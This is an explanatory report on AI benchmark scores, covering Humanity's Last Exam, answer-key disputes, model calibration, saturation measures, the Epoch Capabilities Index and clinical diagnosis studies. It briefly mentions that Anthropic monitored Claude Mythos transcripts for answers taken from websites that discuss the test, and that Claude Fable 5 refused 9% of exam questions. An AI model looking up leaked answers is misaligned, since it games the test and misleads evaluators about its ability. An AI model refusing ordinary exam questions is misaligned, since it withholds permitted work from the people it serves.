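The figures for o1 and GPT-5 come from the organisers, and the others from the developers. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the December 2025 score.

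Without tools, the top score rose by 40 points in about 13 months, or three points a month. Deep research, which searches the web and runs code, scored about 26% half a year before GPT-5 reached a similar score without tools. That early lead came from both the tools and an underlying model stronger than o1. The two Mythos scores show the effect of tools more clearly because they come from the same model, which scored 7.9 points higher with tools.

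In the run with tools, Anthropic blocked known websites that discuss the test, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the company's results. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs that Mythos had found an answer on such a site, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. Without these steps, leaked answers could raise the score.

Even without web access, a model released after January 2025 may have been trained on the public questions. The organisers keep a private set to check whether models do better on the public ones.

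When the organisers grouped the answers of six reasoning models by length, accuracy rose steadily up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. Models probably write most on the questions that are hardest for them, so the fall doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes them worse.

Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* provides third-party scores for newer models on the 2,158 text-only questions. Claude Fable 5 leads with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. The difference is 13 questions, well within what chance could produce. Fable's score includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was used when Fable refused a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, Fable was right on about 58% of the questions it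 answered.

Neither of the strongest public models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have a widely reported HLE score. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's launch graphs for Astra, and HLE is not one of them. One of the nine, Agents' Last Exam, is a different test of multistep professional work.

### Whether models reached 50% by the end of 2025

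*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), the preprint that introduced the test, said it was plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The version published in Nature four weeks after that date omits the sentence. Whether models exceeded 50% in time depends on which scores are counted.

| Conditions | Score in 2025 | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, no tools | 41.0% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | No |
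| Text-only questions, with tools | 50.7% (Grok 4 Heavy) | Yes |
| Random sample of 1,369 questions, with tools, several models combined | 52.15% (Sup AI) | Yes |

xAI announced the 50.7% in July 2025, when the same system had 44.4% on the full test. The choice of questions therefore decided whether Grok 4 Heavy passed 50%.

The third score comes from a December 2025 press release by Sup AI (2025), a company whose system sends each question to several other companies' models and combines their answers. The system also retried questions when confidence was low. Sup AI gives a margin of error of ±2.65 points, which would just include 50%. But its sample was more than half of the test, and correcting for that reduces the margin to about ±1.8 points. If the sample was random, the system would probably have scored above 50% on the full test under the same settings. The organisers did not endorse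 the result, and a combination of several models is arguably not what they meant by "models".

The preprint's own scores came from single models without tools, so the first row of the table is the fairest test. In that row, models were nine points short of 50% at the deadline and passed it some months later. The preprint called the outcome only plausible, so this miss does not make its statement wrong. The statement was still much more accurate than the 2021 forecasts for MMLU and MATH, and it overestimated progress where they had underestimated it.

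### The dispute over the official answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. The audit used Crow, FutureHouse's own literature-searching program, and outside experts. According to Ríos's summary, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

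FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers chose questions. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers confirm that they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution.

The filter increases the share of questions with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and that models never matched one. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. A test built this way therefore needs much more careful checking than one whose questions were not filtered by whether models failed them.

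The organisers had audited the test before releasing it. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of questions in full, then discuss any disagreement with the question's author and the organisers until they reached a consensus. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers in the public test. In reply to FutureHouse, they also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of those answers.

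The organisers also found that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. That is close to FutureHouse's result, so the dispute is largely about how many experts have to object. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled a question others had doubted. The organisers added that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search cannot confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

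Both methods are probably biased. FutureHouse's would count a correct but unpublished finding as an error if older papers disagreed with it. The organisers' method gave a say to question writers, who had good reason to defend work that had earned them co-authorship and perhaps money. The true error rate in chemistry and biology is probably between 18% and 30%. Even 18% is high for a test on which developers advertise gains of a few points.

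The organisers had corrected the released test once before FutureHouse audited it, so the errors FutureHouse reported had survived that correction. The organisers had invited the public to report errors until March 21, 2025, removed the questions they confirmed were faulty, and replaced some of them from a reserve. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of checked questions. The organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they will keep correcting and extending, for researchers to use once models' scores on the original approach the limit set by its faulty questions.

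If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, the highest score that knowledge alone could earn is about 85%, and lucky guesses might add a point. Mythos Preview's 56.8% without tools would then be about two-thirds of that 85%.

### The 90% for human experts

Live Science states that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, and many other articles repeat this figure. Live Science gives no source for it, and the Nature paper reports no human baseline, so the 90% should not be treated as a measurement.

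The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with the organisers' audits. If experts who have discussed a question at length still reject 15.4% of the official answers, experts working alone are unlikely to match 90% of them. Sampling error makes 90% slightly more plausible, since 15.4% in a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 2.6 points. But to reach 90%, experts would also have to make almost no mistakes of their own, even on questions as specialised as one about a single bone in one family of birds.

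A real human baseline would be expensive. Testers would have to find specialists in more than 100 subjects who had not written the questions, and decide how narrowly to match each person to a field, because a mathematician could fail most of the mathematics questions outside their own specialty. No individual would come close to 90% on the whole test. Models may therefore already outscore every individual while still scoring below a well-chosen team, but nobody has the data to confirm this.

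### Confident wrong answers

The organisers also asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. To measure how far models were from this, the organisers grouped answers by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = √(Σ *w*(*c* − *a*)²)

where *w* is a group's share of all answers, *c* its average confidence and *a* its accuracy. A model that claimed 95% confidence every time and was right 5% of the time would have an error of 90%.

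The formula also implies that a model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error. The last column of the table lists this upper limit.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text only) | 8.5% | 73% | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
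| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |

The filter exaggerates calibration error for the models the organisers used to select questions. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence on 1,000 questions gets 800 right. If a test contained only the 200 it missed, its calibration error would be 80%. The scoring also raised the error slightly by treating replies with no stated confidence as 100% confident.

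However, the overconfidence is real. R1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not used to filter the questions, and their calibration errors were still above 70%. A table from August 2025, reproduced in another copy of Wikipedia's article, lists calibration errors of 78% to 84% for five text-only models.

Calibration has improved in at least one model, GPT-5. Part of any improvement is automatic, because a model whose stated confidence stays at 90% will have a smaller calibration error as its accuracy rises. That could explain all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage over o1, since its accuracy was 14 points higher and its error only 11 points lower. GPT-5's accuracy was 17 points higher than o1's, but its error was 33 points lower, so its stated confidence must also have been lower. Its error was still 50%, which made its confidence a poor guide to which answers to trust. Sup AI reported an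 error of 35% for its combined system, but it used a different formula that usually gives lower values.

### What a high score would show

The organisers expected models to reach high scores quickly, as they had on earlier tests. They thought a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, and knowledge at the frontier of science. They wrote that it would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own, or that it was artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

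A high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not necessarily show expert-level performance. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, the humanities 9% and engineering 4%, so a model could score well overall and still be weak in the humanities or engineering. Some questions also test obscure facts more than expertise, and the organisers' guidelines allowed trivia and local customs. Experts did not take the test, which makes "expert-level" harder to justify.

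A high score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would not by itself show that a model can do research. Every HLE question has a short answer that somebody already knows, while a researcher has to choose a problem without knowing whether it has a solution. The organisers hoped that HLE would reach the limit of what such questions can measure and so speed the move to tests of more open-ended work.

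## How scores flatten and what can still be measured

Of the seven cases, only Humanity's Last Exam still leaves the best models much room to improve. On nearly all the others, the top score is above 90%, so another year of progress can add only a few points. This compression near 100% makes AI progress look slower than it is. Researchers can correct for it, and they can still compare models whose scores on a test are too close to tell apart, but every method they use relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

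### The cases side by side

| Test | First score | Human comparison | When a model passed it | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 89.8%, estimated for experts | December 2023 | 92.3% (o1, September 2024) |
| US bar exam, multiple choice | 50.3% (GPT-3.5, December 2022) | 68%, average student | March 2023 | 93.5% (ChatGPT 5.2, March 2026) |
| Law school finals | C+ average (ChatGPT, 2023) | B+, class average | By spring 2025 | Between A− and A (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) |
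| MedQA | 36.7% (BioBERT-Large, September 2020) | 87%, estimated for experts | After May 2023 | 96.9% (GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026) |
| CFA Level I | 63.0% (ChatGPT, 2023) | 70%, assumed pass mark | 2023 | 97.6% (Gemini 3.0 Pro, 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 69.7%, experts with PhDs | September 2024 | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 8.0% (o1, January 2025) | none measured | unknown | 56.8% (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |

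Some rows pair results that are not strictly comparable. The earlier law school grades come from Minnesota and the later ones from Maryland, and the two CFA scores come from different mock exams.

The dates in the fourth column depend heavily on how high the human comparison score is. Models passed the bar exam's 68% within months of the first score and GPQA's 69.7% within a year. The human estimates for MMLU and MedQA are near 90%, where each further point is harder to gain, and models took more than two and a half years to pass either. If the comparison for MedQA were its pass mark of 60%, the date would be December 2022. The column therefore cannot show in which field AI caught up with people first.

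### Why the curve bends

A test usually has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. When a weak model improves slightly, it gains only the easy questions. The same improvement lets a mid-level model answer many more, while a strong model has only the hardest left to gain. The score therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that benchmark scores generally follow roughly this shape, both over time and as developers use more computing power.

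The usual way to straighten the curve is to convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Scores of 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% have log-odds of 0, 1.39, 2.20 and 2.94. The rise from 50% to 80% is therefore 1.39 in log-odds, and the rise from 90% to 95% is about 0.75. The second rise is one-sixth of the first in points but more than half of it in log-odds.

Suppose a model's successors gain exactly one unit of log-odds every year.

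| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 11.9% | |
| 1 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

Somebody watching only the scores would see rapid progress in years two and three and almost none in year six, although the underlying pace never changed. A small improvement raises the score by about *p*(1 − *p*) times its size, so the same improvement adds about five times as many points at 50% as at 95%.

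MMLU scores rose more slowly after GPT-4, though the slowdown looks milder in log-odds. The test's practical range is 25% to about 95%, because guessing earns 25% and some questions are faulty. Rescaling the scores to that range before taking log-odds makes the slowdown look milder still.

| Measure of yearly progress on MMLU | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 17.0 | 3.9 |
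| Log-odds | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Log-odds, with a range of 25% to 95% | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Log-odds, with a range of 25% to 94% | 1.23 | 1.06 |

Progress slowed by more than three-quarters or by about one-seventh, depending on the measure. Moving the assumed ceiling by one point accounts for half of the slowdown in the third row. Nobody knows MMLU's true ceiling to within a point, so nobody can tell from its scores how much progress slowed.

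Another weakness of log-odds is that they are noisy near the top of the scale. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, going from two wrong answers to one raises the log-odds by 0.70, half as much as going from 50% to 80%. The standard error of a score in log-odds is 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), which for this test is 0.14 at 50% and 0.33 at 95%. Converting scores to log-odds therefore recovers the size of a late gain but also magnifies the noise in it.

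The units also differ between tests, so GPQA's rise of 3.7 units in three years and MedQA's rise of 4.0 in six don't show that models learned science twice as fast as medicine. MedQA's series includes two slow years before GPT-4. And if a test's questions are all about equally hard, its score rises quickly when models reach that level, while scores climb slowly on a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

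### How many tests are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues made the most systematic count of saturated tests. They started with 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports that AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring and current results, mostly ones that appeared in at least five reports, and added some others for variety. The final 60 included MMLU, MedQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Twenty-three researchers recorded each test's properties, such as age, size, language and answer format.

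To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best score *s*₁ and the score of the *k*th-best model, *s*ₖ, and divide it by a standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*ₖ)/√[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ))/*N*]

The saturation index, exp(−*R*²), is 1 when the top models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. By default *k* is 5. *N* is an "effective" number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues set at the square root of the actual number.

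On this measure, 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were above 0.9. Humanity's Last Exam scored 0.22, because 11.4 points separated its first and fifth models. The 60 tests are mostly ones that developers like to report, so the share of saturated tests among all benchmarks could be quite different.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently when the researchers considered all the properties together. About 43% of tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference alone is too small to rule out chance. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated. More questions mean a smaller standard error, which raises *R* and lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

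Several features that test makers might expect to slow saturation made no detectable difference. Tests with free-form answers saturated as much as those with fixed options. Tests in several languages seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months newer on average. Expert-written tests seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

Keeping the questions private did not detectably protect tests from saturation either. Only four of the 60 tests were private, though, so even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed. There is also little reason to expect one, because secrecy prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a model that has learned the subject will do well anyway. A saturated private test is still better evidence of ability than a saturated public one.

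### The index worked out for GPQA Diamond

In Vals AI's last GPQA Diamond ranking, the first model scored 95.45% and the third scored 94.70%, a gap of 0.75 points. If *N* is √198, or about 14, the standard error is 8.2 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives an *R* of about 0.09, and the index, exp(−*R*²), is 0.99. If *N* is the full 198 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points, *R* is 0.34 and the index is 0.89.

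Akhtar and colleagues normally compare the first model with the fifth, which scored 93.94%. This comparison doubles the gap to 1.51 points and makes the choice of *N* matter much more.

| Models compared | *N* = 14 | *N* = 198 |
|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| First and fifth | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The researchers' labels for the same ranking range from "very high" to "moderate" saturation. Taking the square root of the number of questions treats GPQA Diamond as a 14-question quiz, on which almost any two good models would look alike. The square root has a stronger effect on larger tests. On MMLU's 14,079 questions, a gap between 92% and 90% is almost six standard errors, and the index is practically zero. With the square root, the same gap gives an index of 0.75, which counts as high saturation.

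The researchers made the adjustment because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the real question counts, the largest tests would hardly ever count as saturated, however close their top scores were. But the adjusted result is no longer a standard error in the ordinary sense, and it cannot show whether two particular models really differ. Using the full 198 questions is better for that comparison, though it still overstates the noise because all the models answered the same questions.

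The index ranks tests in a similar order whether it uses the square root of the number of questions or the full number, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings. However, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of five bands after that change. The finding that older tests tend to be more saturated is therefore more reliable than the count of 29 out of 60.

The index also does not check whether scores are near the ceiling, which is half of the definition of saturation. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 when the best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model might end it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index by type of task. On mathematics tests with high saturation, top scores were nearly perfect, but on most writing tests they levelled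 off well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that some tasks have a limit below 100% because the right answer depends on information missing from the question, such as a reader's taste. That is plausible for writing, and perhaps for exam questions on which experts disagree, but we can't tell from a flat score alone whether a plateau is permanent.

### Curves fitted to the best scores

If scores follow an S-curve, fitting one to past results should show where they will level off. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried this on five tests with results up to December 2025. For each test, he fitted three shapes to the best score to date at each point: a straight line, a logistic curve (a symmetrical S that becomes a straight line when scores are converted to log-odds) and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S). He chose among them using a standard measure that rewards a close fit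 and penalises extra parameters.

| Test | Number of best scores | Shape chosen | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | none |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10 | Straight line | none |

Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded the estimated GPQA ceiling of 92% almost immediately, scoring 95.45% in Vals AI's test after its release in February 2026. The logistic curve had fitted the earlier scores much better than a straight line, so progress in points was indeed slowing. But when a curve with four adjustable parameters is fitted to only eight scores, its estimated ceiling tends to be close to the best score so far.

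The MMLU estimate agrees well with the rough ceiling of 95% that faulty questions imply. This could be a coincidence, since the estimate is based on seven scores and the logistic curve fitted only slightly better than a straight line. The other three results cannot be right as forecasts, because no score can reach 104% and a rising straight line must eventually pass 100%. Fitted ceilings summarize past scores reasonably well, but a ceiling calculated from errors in the answer key is better evidence of where scores will stop.

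### Comparing how models reach right answers

Two models may both answer a question correctly, one directly and the other after several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to use such differences to evaluate models, simulating saturation with tests that are not yet saturated. For each half-year, it treats the questions that the three strongest models from the previous half-year all answered correctly as the "saturated" test. It uses the remaining, harder questions to measure how good the newer models are.

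The researchers then tried to predict the newer models' ability on the hard questions from their correct answers to the easy ones. They put all the models on one scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The best approach was to have a language model read two models' full working side by side and judge which seemed more capable. Across 16 models, this reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, so the typical error on the ability scale fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. Measuring the length and style of the answers, or scoring each one separately, was much less accurate.

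The comparison somewhat favors the method because the baseline gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if progress had stopped. A forecast that continued the trend would have been harder to beat. The improvement was statistically clear only in programming and cybersecurity. In science, where the questions included GPQA Diamond, the error fell from 0.65 to 0.21, but there were so few models that the drop could have been due to chance.

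The method failed badly when reasoning models arrived in early 2025. In mathematics, judges calibrated on the models of late 2024 placed five reasoning models two to three units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges only about halved the squared error. This failure matters because a method for measuring progress beyond a saturated test is most useful when a new kind of model appears.

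Companies usually hide the reasoning of their best models, which also makes the method harder to use. In science, the squared error more than tripled when the judges could not see the models' reasoning. The method still worked without it for six such models on programming tasks, where the judges could also see the models' use of tools, but an exam answer without its reasoning gives them much less information.

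### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely applicable solution is to connect many tests, so that harder ones take over where easier ones level off. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho and colleagues developed with funding from Google DeepMind. The index gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score is

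score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Equivalently, the log-odds of the score are *α*(*C* − *D*). A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means the questions are similarly difficult, so models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of capability.

On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.25, a model at 150 should score 92% and one at 160 should score 99%, so ten units of progress add only seven points. On a harder test with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, the same two models should score 22% and 78%, a gap of 55 points. The index gets most of its information about these two models from the harder test.

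A computer estimates the difficulties, along with the capabilities and slopes, by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. When some models have taken both of two tests, their scores link the difficulty of one test to that of the other. The figures accompanying Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* (2025) include a chain of such links in mathematics.

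| Model | Index | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 116.8 | 70% | | |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 140.5 | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 149.6 | | 91% | 27% |

None of the three tests has scores for both Llama 2 and GPT-5. GPT-4 scored near the top of the first test and near the bottom of the second, so its results connect the two. Later models connect the second test to the third.

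Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scale has no maximum. It now uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. A ten-point gain is meant to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but this follows from the formula and has not been observed.

The index can show changes that scores on a single exam do not. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose almost twice as fast after spring 2024 as before. MMLU scores were levelling off at that time, so anyone who relied on them would have concluded that progress was slowing. The finding is only suggestive, because they also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none when they used the same procedure.

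### Where the index is least certain

A saturated test adds little information to the index. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a simplified version of the index's model. A score in the middle of a test's range gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75 for an AI model's capability, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4, a margin about five times as wide. According to the post, its assumption of constant noise fits poorly near the ends of the curve, where scores vary less, so the real loss of precision is probably smaller. Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and programming include only models that have scored between 5% and 95% on at least two relevant tests.

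When a test is so hard that almost every model scores near zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The method also inherits the faults of the tests it combines, including wrong official answers and scores that developers selected to look good. Epoch AI limits the selection problem by running some tests itself and using independent rankings. Because the method uses average scores and not individual answers, dividing one test into two would double that test's influence.

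The boldest assumption is that a single number can describe a model. In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 mini had nearly the same index score (139.9 and 140.1), but they scored 60% and 78% on the competition problems. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images.

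Krakauer tested the assumption with principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying factors that best explain a set of scores. One factor explained 90% of the variation across 19 models and five tests, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Some of that agreement arises because later models are better at everything, and the figure was 77% with the trend over time removed. The share explained by one factor also fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among models released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising their models, but each group had only seven models, so the evidence for a decline is tentative. A single number still captures most of the differences among models, though perhaps less well than in 2023.

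A single scale captures much less when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, points out that most people solve nearly all of certain abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the reverse pattern. No single scale can place people above models on the puzzles and below them on GPQA, so the post uses four capabilities instead of one and estimates where groups of people fall on each. Epoch AI's single index can rank models whose exam scores have flattened, but no one point on it marks where a model equals a person.

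## Exam scores and performance at professional work

Researchers can find out what an AI model can do for a hospital or law firm by giving it professional tasks and comparing its results with those of professionals. A ranking of models doesn't show what even the best one can do. Most of the detailed evidence is from medicine, where models first got passing scores on licensing questions in late 2022. Newer models with higher exam scores have generally done better on clinical tasks too. But a high score has been a poor guide to how well a particular model does those tasks, and an even poorer guide to how well people do with its help.

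### Published cases and emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Most of the experiments used o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. In one, o1-preview read 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and wrote a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms) for each. The right diagnosis was on its list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%.

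The model scored 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. These percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, so memorization could have helped a little, but it can't explain most of the score.

The paper's most quoted result comes from five cases about what to do next for a patient. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using ordinary reference sources. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97% and physicians with ordinary sources scored 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant. o1-preview was also not significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous conditions they must not miss.

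The last experiment, which was the closest to real work, used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The full version of o1 and two senior physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis from the text available at each of three points in the visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

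| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and only two at admission. Two physicians are also a small sample of the profession. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) called the model's abilities superhuman in an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published abstract does not use that word.

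Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency medicine experiment as a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mainly decide who needs care first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the anaesthetist Joseph Alderman adds that diagnosis from written information is a small part of most doctors' work, which also includes listening to patients, examining them and reassuring their families.

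### When the system has to ask the questions

In those experiments, somebody else had already collected the facts about the patient. Microsoft tested whether its system MAI-DxO could collect them itself, and published the results in Science on October 22, 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the set-up. MAI-DxO or a physician starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A program called the Gatekeeper answers from the full case file. If the file has no result for a test, the Gatekeeper makes one up without disclosing this.

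According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 New England Journal of Medicine cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials got 36.1% right. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. The tests MAI-DxO ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians ordered.

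MAI-DxO has a language model play several doctors who discuss the case, but this adds little accuracy when the model is strong. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases by itself. The discussion added about four points and cut the cost of tests, which had been $8,400 per case, by about $3,000. It helped the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

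The physicians' scores are a less reliable standard than they look. Hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team, but the study compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone. The physicians' scores also vary between studies. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which announced Microsoft's first results, reported that MAI-DxO scored up to 85%, more than four times the physicians' rate, so the physicians scored about 20%. In 2026, MAI-DxO scored about the same, but the physicians scored 36.1%.

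The comparison in emergency cases is just as unstable. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists a different simulation that also used records from the MIMIC-IV hospital database, in which physicians scored 78.1% and the AI system 87.8%. It covered only eight diagnoses, which probably made it easier. The AI scored higher in both studies, by 34 points in Microsoft's and about 10 in the other.

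Some of the official diagnoses may also be wrong. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of Microsoft's emergency records and corrected the diagnosis in 13 of them. If those records were typical and nobody corrected the rest, even a perfect diagnostician would score only in the 80s, so MAI-DxO's 80.3% could be close to the maximum.

### The study with an 80% failure rate

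Rao, Esmail and colleagues reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (JAMA Network Open, 2026). They tested 21 models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from an online medical manual. The models first selected possible diagnoses, then chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment. They received more information at each stage, even if they had failed the previous one.

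Every model's average accuracy was between 81% and 90%. But all of them failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the researchers' hospital group. They failed on the final diagnosis less than 40% of the time, HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports.

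These figures are consistent because models had to select all the correct options, and an answer counted as a failure if it left out one correct option or included one wrong one. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%.

Differential diagnosis was still the models' weakest area. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy there was about 21 percentage points lower than on final diagnosis, a substantial gap but much less alarming than the failure rate. No doctors answered the questions, so nobody knows how often a doctor would have selected exactly the right set.

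Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model fails whether it lists one condition too many or one too few. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), the senior researcher cites how little models have improved at differential diagnosis since 2023, but all-or-nothing marking could hide some improvement. In the ten-option example, a model that went from 80% to 85% accuracy on each option would still fail four times out of five.

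### Members of the public with a chatbot

Those studies each tested a model working alone, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether a model could help people with no medical training. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine experiencing one or two of ten medical scenarios at home, such as that of a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to say what the condition might be and choose one of five courses of action, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

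The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

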